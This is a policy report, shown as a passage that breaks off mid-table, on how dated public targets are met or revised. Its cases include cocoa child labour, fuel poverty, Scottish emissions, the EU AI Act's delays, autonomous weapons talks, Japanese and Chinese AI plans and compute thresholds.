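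The industry then said it aimed to reach all cocoa farmers with its programmes by 2025. This target covered only what companies did, so they could meet it while child labour continued to rise. A successor agreement for 2024 to 2029 aims at "progressive elimination" of child labour, according to the International Cocoa Initiative's *2024-2029 Framework of Action*.

### Fuel poverty in England

A law passed in 2000 required the British government to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that nobody in England lived in fuel poverty, meaning on a low income in a home too expensive to keep warm. *The Hills Fuel Poverty Review Interim Report* explains that the law allowed fifteen years from the publication of a strategy, which came out in 2001, so the deadline became November 2016. Officials counted a household as fuel-poor if it needed to spend at least 10 per cent of its income on energy.

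The count of fuel-poor households rose with energy prices. In 2011 ministers asked John Hills of the London School of Economics to review the measure. He concluded that it was not fit for purpose, because it swung too much with energy prices and included some well-off people in expensive homes. He proposed a measure called Low Income High Costs, which counts a household as fuel-poor if its energy costs are higher than typical and its income after energy costs is below the poverty line (Poverty and Social Exclusion, *Coalition ditches fuel poverty target*).

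Ministers adopted the new measure of fuel poverty in 2013. Under the old measure, 3.2 million households were in fuel poverty, according to Carbon Brief's *Parliamentary committee challenges weakening of government fuel poverty targets* (2013), and under the new one the figure for 2012 was 2.36 million. That July the government also introduced an amendment that replaced the duty to end fuel poverty by 2016 with a duty to "address" it by a date ministers would choose later.

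The UK government's stated reason for dropping the old target was that Hills had shown fuel poverty to be a long-term structural problem, so a target of ending it was no longer appropriate. This reasoning follows from the new measure and has some logic. Suppose insulation halved the energy costs of every home in England. The typical cost would halve too, so any home that had been above it would still be above it, and only the income condition could take those households off the list. The UK government's *Fuel poverty, England 2013* shows the new count falling only from 2.36 million households to 2.35 million in a year.

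In December 2014 the government set a new legal target to bring as many fuel-poor homes as reasonably practicable up to a good energy-efficiency rating by 2030. In *Cutting the cost of keeping warm*, the UK government's 2015 strategy explaining the target, the minister conceded that it had "taken too long to come". The later target has an advantage, since ministers can insulate homes but cannot control gas prices. But the change also meant that the original pledge could not be judged in 2016.

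### Scotland's 75 per cent

In 2018 Scotland's government proposed cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 66 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030. In May 2019 its official adviser, the independent Climate Change Committee, recommended 70 per cent, with net zero emissions by 2045. In the final debate two opposition parties proposed higher targets, Labour 75 per cent and the Greens 80, and the government accepted 75 (Kerr 2024, *Climate Change (Emissions Reduction Targets)(Scotland) Bill*). The Act set a target for each year from 2021 to 2029 by drawing a straight line between the 2020 and 2030 targets.

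Scotland met its 2020 target, largely because the pandemic cut emissions by 12 per cent in a year, and then began missing annual targets again. The government also postponed its plan for reaching the 2030 target of a 75 per cent cut, which was due in draft by November 2023. In March 2024 its advisers, the Climate Change Committee, said they no longer believed the 2030 target could be met. According to *Scotland’s 2030 climate goals are no longer credible* (2024), meeting it would require emissions from heating buildings to fall almost ten times as fast as before, and those from transport almost four times as fast.

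A month later the minister responsible accepted that the target was "out of reach" (McAllan, 2024, *Climate Change Committee Scotland report*). She blamed the UK government for retreating on climate policy and for cutting Scotland's capital budget by 9 per cent. She promised a law that would keep the 2045 goal but replace annual targets with five-year limits on emissions, known as carbon budgets. Her government had to move quickly because the existing law required it to publish a draft plan by November 2024 showing how Scotland would meet a target ministers no longer thought possible. The Scottish Parliament's *Stage 1 report on the Climate Change (Emissions Reduction Targets) (Scotland) Bill* (2024) "regretfully" accepted that the government had no alternative. The change became law that November.

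Scottish ministers proposed the new budgets in 2025. According to REHIS, a professional body for environmental health, average emissions would be 57 per cent below the 1990 level in 2026–2030, 69 per cent below in 2031–2035 and 80 per cent below in 2036–2040. Under the old straight-line path, the average cut for 2026–2030 would have been about 70 per cent. If the two sets of accounts are comparable, Scotland is now allowed to emit roughly 40 per cent more in those five years than under the old law, and it will reach a 75 per cent cut in about 2035 or 2036.

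By 2024 emissions were 50.5 per cent below the 1990 level, according to the Scottish Government's *Scottish Greenhouse Gas Statistics 2024*. The advisers now find credible plans, or plans with only some risks, for 91 per cent of the cuts needed for the first budget, but for only 64 per cent of those for the second and 58 per cent for the third, according to Holyrood's *Long-term climate targets still at ‘significant risk’* (2026). The looser target is achievable, and most of the difficult work now falls in the 2030s.

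### Who could deliver

| Target | Owner | Budget | Measure | Judge | Consequence of missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing by end of 1969 | NASA | Almost quadrupled in two years | Landing and safe return | Anyone watching | Humiliation in the space race |
| 90% cleaner cars by 1975 | Each carmaker | Carmakers' own money | Grams per mile | EPA, subject to the courts | Fines; no permission to sell |
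| 3% of GDP on research by 2010 | Governments and businesses jointly | No dedicated money | Spending as a share of GDP | EU statisticians | None |
| Worst forms of child labour in cocoa down 70% by 2020 | Companies, two producer governments and donors | $17 million pledged in 2010 | Household surveys | Outside researchers | None in law |
| No fuel poverty in England by 2016 | UK government | Set by ministers | Required energy spending as a share of income, until 2013 | Government statisticians | Possible court case, under a loosely worded duty |
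| 75% lower emissions in Scotland by 2030 | Scottish Government | Depended partly on London | Emissions against 1990 | Climate Change Committee | A breach of the law, with no fine |

For the two promises that were delivered, the owner could do most of the work itself. NASA hired contractors and built rockets, and the carmakers designed their own engines. The other four promises depended on people who had promised nothing, such as companies deciding their research budgets, West African farmers, gas suppliers and Scottish homeowners who would have to replace their boilers. The Moon landing also had to succeed only once, whereas ending fuel poverty means improving millions of homes.

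Targets also tended to be met where there was funding or the threat of losing money. Congress gave the carmakers no budget, but it set a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the standards, more than twice the price of a typical new car. By the earlier reasoning about promises, a penalty that large should ensure delivery if the EPA tests every model, but nobody believed the government would shut down an industry that accounted for about a sixth of the economy. Carmakers could meet Ruckelshaus's interim standards with a catalytic converter, so the EPA could credibly enforce them, and the threat led to investment even while the full standards were repeatedly delayed.

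Having an independent judge did not ensure that targets were met. Scotland had the most independent and expert judge of the six cases, and annual targets written into law, but still fell far behind. Its advisers did make the failure public six years before the deadline, while EU statisticians recorded a failure every year for two decades without anyone having to respond. The evidence from English ambulance services suggests that a published verdict works when someone stands to lose by it.

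### Kinds of revision

Changes to a target's date are the easiest to follow because the measure stays the same, so anyone can work out how late the result was, as with American cars. EU lawmakers made this kind of change when they delayed parts of the AI Act.

Changing a measure makes comparison harder. According to Climate Just's *Who are we concerned about?*, the Scottish and English counts of fuel poverty stopped being comparable in 2013, when England changed its definition and the devolved governments kept the 10 per cent one. A new measure can also turn a demand for results into a demand for activity. The cocoa industry's certification began as an assurance about labour practices and became a programme of data collection.

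A revision of scope changes how much a target requires, where, or for whom. The target for child labour in cocoa, for example, was reduced from ending the worst forms to cutting them by 70 per cent, and its coverage was narrowed from West Africa to half of the cocoa areas in two countries. Such changes usually come with a sensible argument that the first target was unrealistic. This is often true, which raises the question of why the party adopted that target.

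Outsiders lose track when several parts of a target change at once. In 2005 the cocoa companies moved their date by three years and halved the area the target covered, so the 2008 result could not show whether they had caught up. Scotland replaced a single-year percentage with a five-year average and also loosened the path. Comparing 75 per cent with 57 per cent overstates the retreat, because the first is a figure for 2030 and the second is an average for 2026 to 2030. The old path's average over those five years, about 70 per cent, gives a fairer comparison, but readers have to calculate it themselves.

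### Justified revisions and moved goalposts

The histories suggest four conditions for a justified revision: the party announces the change before the target date, it bases the change on information that was not available when it set the target, someone still assesses results against the old target, and the party being judged does not decide on the revision alone.

The first condition matters because an early announcement gives others time to object or act. Ruckelshaus ruled in April 1973, while carmakers were still preparing their 1975 models, whereas the chocolate companies conceded failure on the day of their deadline. The second condition excludes reasons that the party created itself. Slow progress counts as new information if a technology proves harder than engineers expected, but not if ministers never wrote a plan. EU leaders met the third condition by default when they left the 3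 per cent figure unchanged. On the fourth, the carmakers had to persuade an agency, a court and Congress, while the cocoa industry issued its new dates jointly with the two lawmakers who might have punished it.

The conditions are evidence, not proof, as a smaller Scottish revision shows. In 2023 the government lowered its 2020 target from a 56 per cent cut in emissions to 48.5 per cent, when the result was already known. Its advisers had recommended this seemingly blatant change because scientists had revised how they estimate emissions, which altered the figures for every year. Scotland met the original target on the old figures and the revised target on the new ones, which put 2020 emissions about 50 per cent below the 1990 level.

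Fuel poverty and the 75 per cent target are the hardest cases, because respectable experts supported both changes.

The English government announced its change three years before the target date. A minister told Parliament that the old measure sent help to the wrong people and that three years of detailed work had changed the government's understanding of the problem (Hansard, 2014). Hills was independent, his criticism of the 10 per cent rule was sound, and Parliament approved the new law. This justifies a new measure but not removing the date, because the government could have kept publishing the old count until November 2016 and reported what it showed. When the UK government opened a consultation on the change in 2012, it said that the number was high and that ministers expected it to rise. Ministers had also chosen the reviewer, the question and the timing. The new measure passes the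 test, but removing the date was goalpost-moving, even if ministers sincerely preferred the new approach.

Critics of that judgment can reply that nobody would have learned anything from a formal verdict in 2016, since everyone already knew the government would miss the target, and that the later target was harder to fudge. Both points are fair, though a recorded failure might have made ministers explain why the previous decade's spending had not been enough.

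Scotland does better on timing and on who decided. Ministers announced the change six years before the target year, after independent advisers had published their assessment, and Parliament voted on it. The evidence that new information justified the change is mixed. McAllan argued that the UK government had changed its policies and cut her budget, which ministers could not have known in 2019. But Kerr reports that when her government postponed its plan in 2023, the advisers' chief executive said he was not sure why the UK change required a delay. Parliament had also set the target five percentage points above the advice. Mike Robinson, of the campaign group Stop Climate Chaos Scotland, told a committee of the Scottish Parliament it was "a failure of action, not a failure of ambition", and the advisers had warned before 2024 that action was lagging.

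The advisers' chief executive offered a better defence, saying that government lawyers would not let ministers publish a plan that missed the legal target. The impossible target had therefore probably been holding up real policy, and if so, keeping it would have led to more emissions than dropping it. This argument supports changing the target but not removing it. The advisers had also urged ministers to reach 75 per cent at the earliest possible date, and the Scottish Parliament's committee asked the government to publish a new year for it, since the public finds such a milestone easier to understand than a carbon budget. The old target no longer has legal force, but Scotland still publishes its emissions every year, so anyone will be able to check the 2030 result against it when the figures appear, probably in 2032. On balance the revision was justified, although ministers should have produced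 a plan earlier.

### How much six cases can support

These cases cannot show how often targets are moved or how often a revision is honest, because each was chosen for how it turned out. Famous cases are also unusual, since few public bodies ever receive anything like NASA's budget. Other moved deadlines cannot be studied because nobody wrote about them, and the disappeared climate targets were discovered only through an audit.

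The features that went with delivery could also match by chance. If a feature has nothing to do with success but is present in two of the six cases, it has a one in 15 chance of matching exactly the two successes, because there are 15 possible pairs. Anyone who checks ten such features, independent of one another, has about an even chance of finding at least one perfect match. The risk is greater here because the features are partly matters of judgment and the outcomes are already known. The Moon and car cases also share more than ownership and money, since both were engineering problems in one rich country during the 1960s and 1970s.

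However, a single case can disprove a claim that something always happens. The Clean Air Act shows that a missed deadline can still bring a large change. Scotland shows that a legal duty, annual checks and a respected independent judge are not enough to ensure that a target is met, and its 2020 adjustment shows that a target can be revised in good faith after its date has passed.

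## Deadlines in AI laws, treaties and national plans

When a law sets a start date, the new duties begin that day unless someone changes the law first. A treaty deadline, by contrast, is met only if governments act. A government only partly controls whether it meets the targets in a national plan, because it can pay for research and factories but cannot order a discovery. Governments have set AI deadlines of all three kinds, and several of the dates have passed.

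### The AI Act's timetable

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The largest stage, set for 2 August 2026, was to cover stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Companies that build AI into products EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, had until August 2027. Makers of both kinds of system must check the data behind them, keep detailed documentation, provide for human oversight and show that the systems are robust.

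The EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the largest stage of the AI Act was due to apply.

| Duty | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | Unchanged |
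| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

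*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment, calls it misleading to say that the EU simply delayed the Act, since lawmakers also added two bans. The amendment also loosened one duty already in force, although the guide says it rolled back none. Since February 2025 companies had had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and the amendment asks them only to take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers also took industrial machinery out of the Act's direct reach and told the Commission to write equivalent rules into the separate law on machines by August 2028.

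The later dates will also permanently exempt some systems. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. The 2024 Act required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030 in any case, but a hiring program first sold to private buyers in 2027 can escape rules that would have covered it under the old timetable. Software changes often, so many of these systems will probably lose the exemption within a few years.

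### Why the standards were late

The Act's requirements are broad, and companies need technical standards to turn them into procedures and tests. Standards are voluntary, but a company that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Without standards, each company has to interpret the law for itself, and regulators in 27 countries may disagree with its interpretation.

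The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these documents in May 2023, more than a year before the Act's final text appeared. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation prepared by the drafting committee, gives the original deadline as April 2025. That would have given companies 16 months to apply the standards before the duties were to begin in August 2026. In 2025 the Commission moved the deadline to that same month. By September 2025 the committee expected to deliver the first standards in the second half of 2026.

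The committee explained that the subject was complex and new, that agreement among businesses, researchers, consumer groups and others takes time, and that many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided to skip the final formal vote on a draft if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. Comments from the consultation would have to wait for the next version.

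CEN-CENELEC published the first standard, on quality management, in July 2026, according to its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulations, gives 14 October as the date it gained legal effect. Other standards were much further behind. The draft on how AI systems log their activity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, was due to go out for consultation in February 2025 but did so in May 2026, and its publication is listed for 30 May 2027. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, reached consultation about eight months late, and its publication is listed for January 2027.

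National governments had also fallen behind. The Act required them to name its enforcement authorities by August 2025, and many missed that deadline. Their delays helped make the extension necessary, and some of the late governments voted for it.

The duties for general-purpose models began on time, although the code of practice meant to explain them was also late. Independent experts working for the Commission finished the code in July 2025, over two months after its deadline and about three weeks before the duties applied. The code concerned few companies and needed no agreement among national standards organisations. For high-risk systems, the Commission depended on bodies it could urge but not order to act, much as EU leaders depended on businesses to help raise research spending to 3 per cent of GDP.

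### A fixed date or a condition

The Commission first proposed a different kind of delay, which in this report's terms was a trigger with a fixed fallback date. Under the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November 2025, the high-risk duties would have started after the Commission formally decided that companies had enough support, six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for AI in regulated products. If the Commission never made that decision, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

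Parliament and national governments removed the trigger and kept the two outer dates. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) says these fixed delays replace a "readiness-linked stop-the-clock mechanism". The two sides adopted their positions in March 2026 and reached agreement on 7 May, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

One argument for the trigger is that companies shouldn't have to meet a requirement before anyone has explained how, since businesses that guess may have to do the work twice. The Commission estimated that its whole package, which contained many changes besides the dates, would save roughly €297 million to €433 million. A trigger also adjusts to unforeseen delays, whereas the amendment that moved the dates took eight months to pass. Under the trigger, the duties could also have started before December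 2027 if the support had been ready sooner.

The main objection to the trigger is that the Commission would have judged its own progress, since it was writing much of the guidance. The draft wording, set out in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), required only that "adequate measures" be available, which left plenty of room for pressure from either side. Companies that wanted more time also had staff on the committee writing the standards. Nobody has shown that they slowed the work, but the trigger would have given them a reason to. The fixed outer dates would have limited how long the rules could be delayed.

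Lawmakers said the fixed dates were needed for "legal certainty" and to avoid further delays. A known date lets a software company, its customers and the regulator prepare for the same day. Under the trigger, a company might have had only six months' notice.

The standards schedule suggests that the choice made less difference than the debate implied. To start the duties before December 2027, the Commission would have had to make its decision before June 2027. The logging standard is not due until 30 May 2027. If it then took three months to gain legal effect, as the quality management standard did, a Commission that waited for it would have decided around the end of August. The duties would then have started six months later, in February 2028, so the outer date would have applied first. The Commission could have started them earlier only by relying on guidelines instead of finished standards.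 A decision at the end of 2026, for example, would have brought the duties in five months sooner. Lawmakers were probably right to give up that possibility in return for companies learning the date in 2026 instead of 2027.

The Commission carried out no formal impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. But it could have compared a fixed start with a conditional one, and lawmakers chose the option it had not proposed.

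A fixed date gets companies to prepare only while they believe it will hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can prepare now or wait. If the date moves again, waiting saves 4, because the company can follow finished standards. If the date holds, waiting costs an extra 6 in rushed work and possible fines. Waiting is then the better choice whenever the chance of another delay is above 60 per cent. The first postponement rewarded the companies that had waited and gave everyone a reason to raise their estimate of that chance. Under the amendment's preamble, the Commission should have the supporting documents ready "in due time", with no consequence if it does not.

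The 16-month delay equals the slip in the standards deadline, from April 2025 to August 2026. If the committee had met its second deadline, companies would have had as much time to prepare as under the original plan. They now look likely to get about six months with the logging standard. The case histories suggested several conditions for a justified revision. The EU does well on notice and on who decided, because the Commission announced the change more than eight months ahead and two other institutions rewrote it. It does less well on new information, because the EU's own institutions and governments caused part of the delay.

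### A treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. In July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to conclude a binding treaty on these weapons by 2026. The treaty would ban those that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate all others. He repeated the appeal that October with the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

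Guterres could only urge governments to meet his deadline. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. The members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement, preferably by the end of 2025, and to report to a review conference in November 2026. They did not decide whether the agreement would be legally binding. The conference was the last realistic chance to open negotiations within the Secretary-General's deadline, but it came far too late for them to be finished in time.

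The UN arms conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The members instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and postponed the decision on whether the text would be legally binding until the group has finished drafting it.

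Accounts differ on which states prevented a stronger outcome. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, names Russia. Jurist names Russia and the United States, and Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, adds Israel. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. The consensus rule makes it hard to know how many other governments would have objected if Russia had not, since a state that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another blocks it.

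Those who wanted a treaty, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, answered that states wrote the laws of war for human decisions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, leaves out that some were only open to negotiating. Even these states would have had no reason to block the talks, so the mandate would very probably have passed on a majority vote.

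Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The claim has some substance, because the expert group previously had to formulate elements of an agreement and now has to write the agreement itself. Russia and the United States are also still taking part in the talks, and a treaty without the main military powers would cover few of the weapons that worry people most.

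The Red Cross said that it "regrets" the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate, and Stop Killer Robots criticised a diluted mandate that delays any ban. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the result more coolly. The critics' strongest point is that the same consensus rule will apply in 2028. A state that does not want a binding text can take part in two years of drafting and then object to a single crucial word. Mills notes that armies already use AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, so the delay has consequences even if the drafting goes well.

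Governments that lose patience with a forum that requires consensus can negotiate a treaty outside it. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s and opened their treaty for signature in December 1997. Another group did the same for cluster munitions between 2007 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. For autonomous weapons, the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, could open negotiations. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for further talks. Supporters would get a binding text sooner this way, but they would have to hope that it influenced the armies of countries that did not join.

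The 2026 date may have helped to focus the campaign and the expert group on the November conference, but there is no way to tell how far the talks would have got without the date. On 24 November, three days after the conference, the Secretary-General asked the Security Council for an urgent launch of treaty negotiations, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In 2023 he had asked governments to finish a treaty by 2026.

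### Red lines by the end of 2026

A second appeal, from outside government, set the same target year. In September 2025, as world leaders met at the UN, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement, on uses and behaviours of AI that should never be allowed. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without permission. The signatories left the final list to governments.

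In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had made no such agreement. When Guterres spoke to the Security Council in late November, he was still asking governments to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to check the risks, both of which an agreement with enforcement would need.

The signatories of the red lines appeal allowed 15 months for an agreement, and arms treaties have seldom come together that quickly. The landmine treaty took about 14 months after Canada proposed it at a meeting in Ottawa, but it concerned a weapon that everyone could recognise, and campaigners had already worked on it for years. An organiser of the appeal could reply that AI develops too quickly for a longer timetable, and that an urgent date can still get a subject onto the agenda. If the date is meant to draw attention, then whether the end-of-2026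 deadline is met is a poor measure of the appeal's success.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, the Secretary-General set another deadline, urging governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). As a first step, they could agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

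The proposal came from a different source than the red lines deadline and asks for something different, so it does not revise that deadline. A "framework" is a much lower bar than a list of prohibitions with enforcement, and governments could claim to have met it with a short statement of principles. But governments can agree on a testing regime before they settle which results should lead to a ban, so testing may be the more practical place to start.

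The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit* notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, before the year is up. Nobody has the job of announcing in November 2027 whether governments met the deadline. A new Secretary-General could change that by asking a specific UN body to report on the result.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

National AI plans have a longer history than AI treaties. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build what it called fifth-generation computers. Engineers of the time sorted earlier computers into four generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes to chips with many thousands of transistors. The new machines would differ in how they worked, storing facts and rules and using many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from them.

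The plan set a speed target of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, when machines of the early 1980s performed between 10,000 and 100,000. A logical inference is a small step of reasoning, such as concluding from "Socrates is a man" and "all men are mortal" that Socrates is mortal. Planning documents also described systems that would understand speech, answer questions and translate between languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy.

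The programme had an owner and funding, both of which were associated with delivery in the case histories. The ministry set up a central institute, eight electronics companies lent it researchers, and the government spent over ¥50 billion, about $400 million. The ten years ended on schedule in 1992, and two more years followed for spreading the results.

The institute built parallel machines, the largest of which had several hundred processors and roughly reached the bottom of the planned range of speeds. Over time, researchers concentrated on these machines and the logic-based software to run on them, and the programme produced no computer that could converse or translate as described in its early documents. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the effort had missed many of its goals and had failed to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The ministry offered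 the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the institute, complained that outsiders had exaggerated the programme's aims. He was partly right, because the programme was basic research and foreign commentators had described it as a plan to take over the world's computer industry. But the translation figures came from Japanese planners. The programme had one measured goal and several vague or visionary ones, which let its supporters and critics judge it by different standards.

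Japan's choice of method hurt the project more than its choice of date. Ordinary processors improved so fast during the 1980s that specialised reasoning machines lost most of their advantage, and few programmers outside the project adopted its style of logic programming. Computers did learn to translate and converse decades later, but by a different method, training on vast amounts of text. Japan's planners had committed to a method for ten years in the hope that it would produce results, whereas American lawmakers in 1970 set limits on car exhaust and let carmakers decide how to meet them.

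In 1983, partly in response to the Japanese plan, the United States started its Strategic Computing Initiative, a military programme in AI and advanced computing, and Britain started the £350 million Alvey Programme. A dated target can thus have its largest effect on rivals who take it more seriously than its owner can justify, and the same may be true when companies announce dates for new AI systems.

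### China's three stages

China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. For each of three years, the plan sets a broad ambition and a target value for the AI industry. The "core" industry consists of AI products and services, while "related" industries use or supply them.

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | Keep pace with the world's leaders | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Be the world's main centre of AI innovation |
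| Core industry, target | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| Related industries, target | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Core industry, official or state-institute figure | About 303 billion | About 1.2 trillion | |
| Core industry, iResearch figure | About 151 billion | About 356 billion | |

The last two rows supposedly measure the same thing. In the first, the 2020 figure comes from a research academy under China's industry ministry, and the 2025 figure is an expected total that the ministry itself gave in January 2026. The second row comes from iResearch, a Chinese market research firm. Its 2025 value is an extrapolation from the firm's 2024 figure of 270 billion yuan, using its forecast of 32 per cent yearly growth.

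By the ministry's figure, China reached three times its 2025 target and passed its 2030 target five years early. By iResearch's figure, it missed the 2025 target by about a tenth. Both figures could be honest, because surveys may count the industry differently. For a company that makes facial-recognition security cameras, one survey might count all its sales, another only the value of its software, and a third nothing. The 2017 plan set a number without a method of counting, so whether China met the target depends on the definition used. The most quoted total comes from the ministry that promotes the industry.

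If the higher figures are right, the target was also too easy to be informative. By the industry ministry's count, the core industry passed 400 billion yuan in 2021, four years before the deadline. The government did not raise the target, so officials did not need to do anything more to show success.

The wider ambition for 2025 was to lead the world in some technologies and applications. Because it covered only "some" of them, it was easy to meet, and China probably met it. In 2025 Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba published several of the strongest models that anyone could download and run. Stanford University's AI Index for that year found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on a widely used test of general knowledge had shrunk from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. American institutions still produced more notable models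 in 2024, 40 against China's 15. The plan also called for an initial set of AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessments by 2025. China had rules for chatbots and similar services from 2023 and for labelling AI-generated content from September 2025, but no general AI law.

The plan's own contribution is much harder to determine. The plan showed local governments and state funds what Beijing wanted, and many of them set up AI programmes and investment funds. But private companies built the leading models, and the American AI industry grew enormously over the same years without any such plan. From October 2022 the United States also restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which no one had allowed for in 2017. Measuring the plan's effect fairly would require knowing how Chinese AI would have developed under the same restrictions without it, and no other country is similar enough to China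 to serve as a comparison.

The 2030 ambition, to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, has no numerical target. China could claim to have met it on patents, since its inventors received about 70 per cent of the world's AI patents granted in 2023, and the United States could deny this by pointing to its most advanced models. In August 2025 the State Council added targets for use, calling for new AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. These percentages look more precise than the older ambitions, but officials will still have to decide what counts as an agent and who counts as using one.

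## Compute thresholds and how time changes what they cover

The set of models that a fixed compute threshold covers changes over time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting duties that began at 10²⁶ operations, a size no known model had reached. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a study by the research group Epoch AI, identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model to pass it. California put the same number into law in September 2025. If current trends continue, the study projects that more than 200 notable models will exceed it by the start of 2030. A rule written for the few most advanced systems would then also apply to many that are years behind them.

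Lawmakers who choose a compute threshold also choose roughly how long it will cover what they intended. Unlike a target year, that period isn't written into the law, and nobody has to report a result when it ends.

### Thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 | Tell the federal government about training plans and safety tests |
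| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, secure it, report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents; large companies must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much as in California, with incidents reported within 72 hours instead of 15 days |
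| Illinois, SB 315 | Scope very similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Much as in California, plus audits by outsiders |

None of these rules stops a company from training a model above the compute threshold. The EU's rules come closest to real control, because since August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). California caps fines at $1 million per violation.

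The EU's AI Act is aimed at models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in that class, but a provider can argue that its model is not. The most advanced models keep improving while the threshold stays fixed, so the presumption grows less accurate every year. In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations.

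DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the Illinois audit requirement the first in any state. Congress has passed nothing comparable. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### How long a number lasts

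Suppose the largest training run today uses C operations, the threshold is T, and the largest runs grow by a factor g each year. They reach the threshold after

t = ln(T/C) / ln g years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts g at 5 since 2020. If the largest run is now a tenth of the threshold, t = ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. The 90 per cent confidence interval for g is 4 to 6, which gives a range of 15 to 20 months. At fivefold annual growth, runs grow 125-fold over the three years in the House draft.

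The growth continues after the largest runs pass the threshold. The next table compares two moments using Epoch's estimates, which are rough.

| | December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed the Act | July 2025 |
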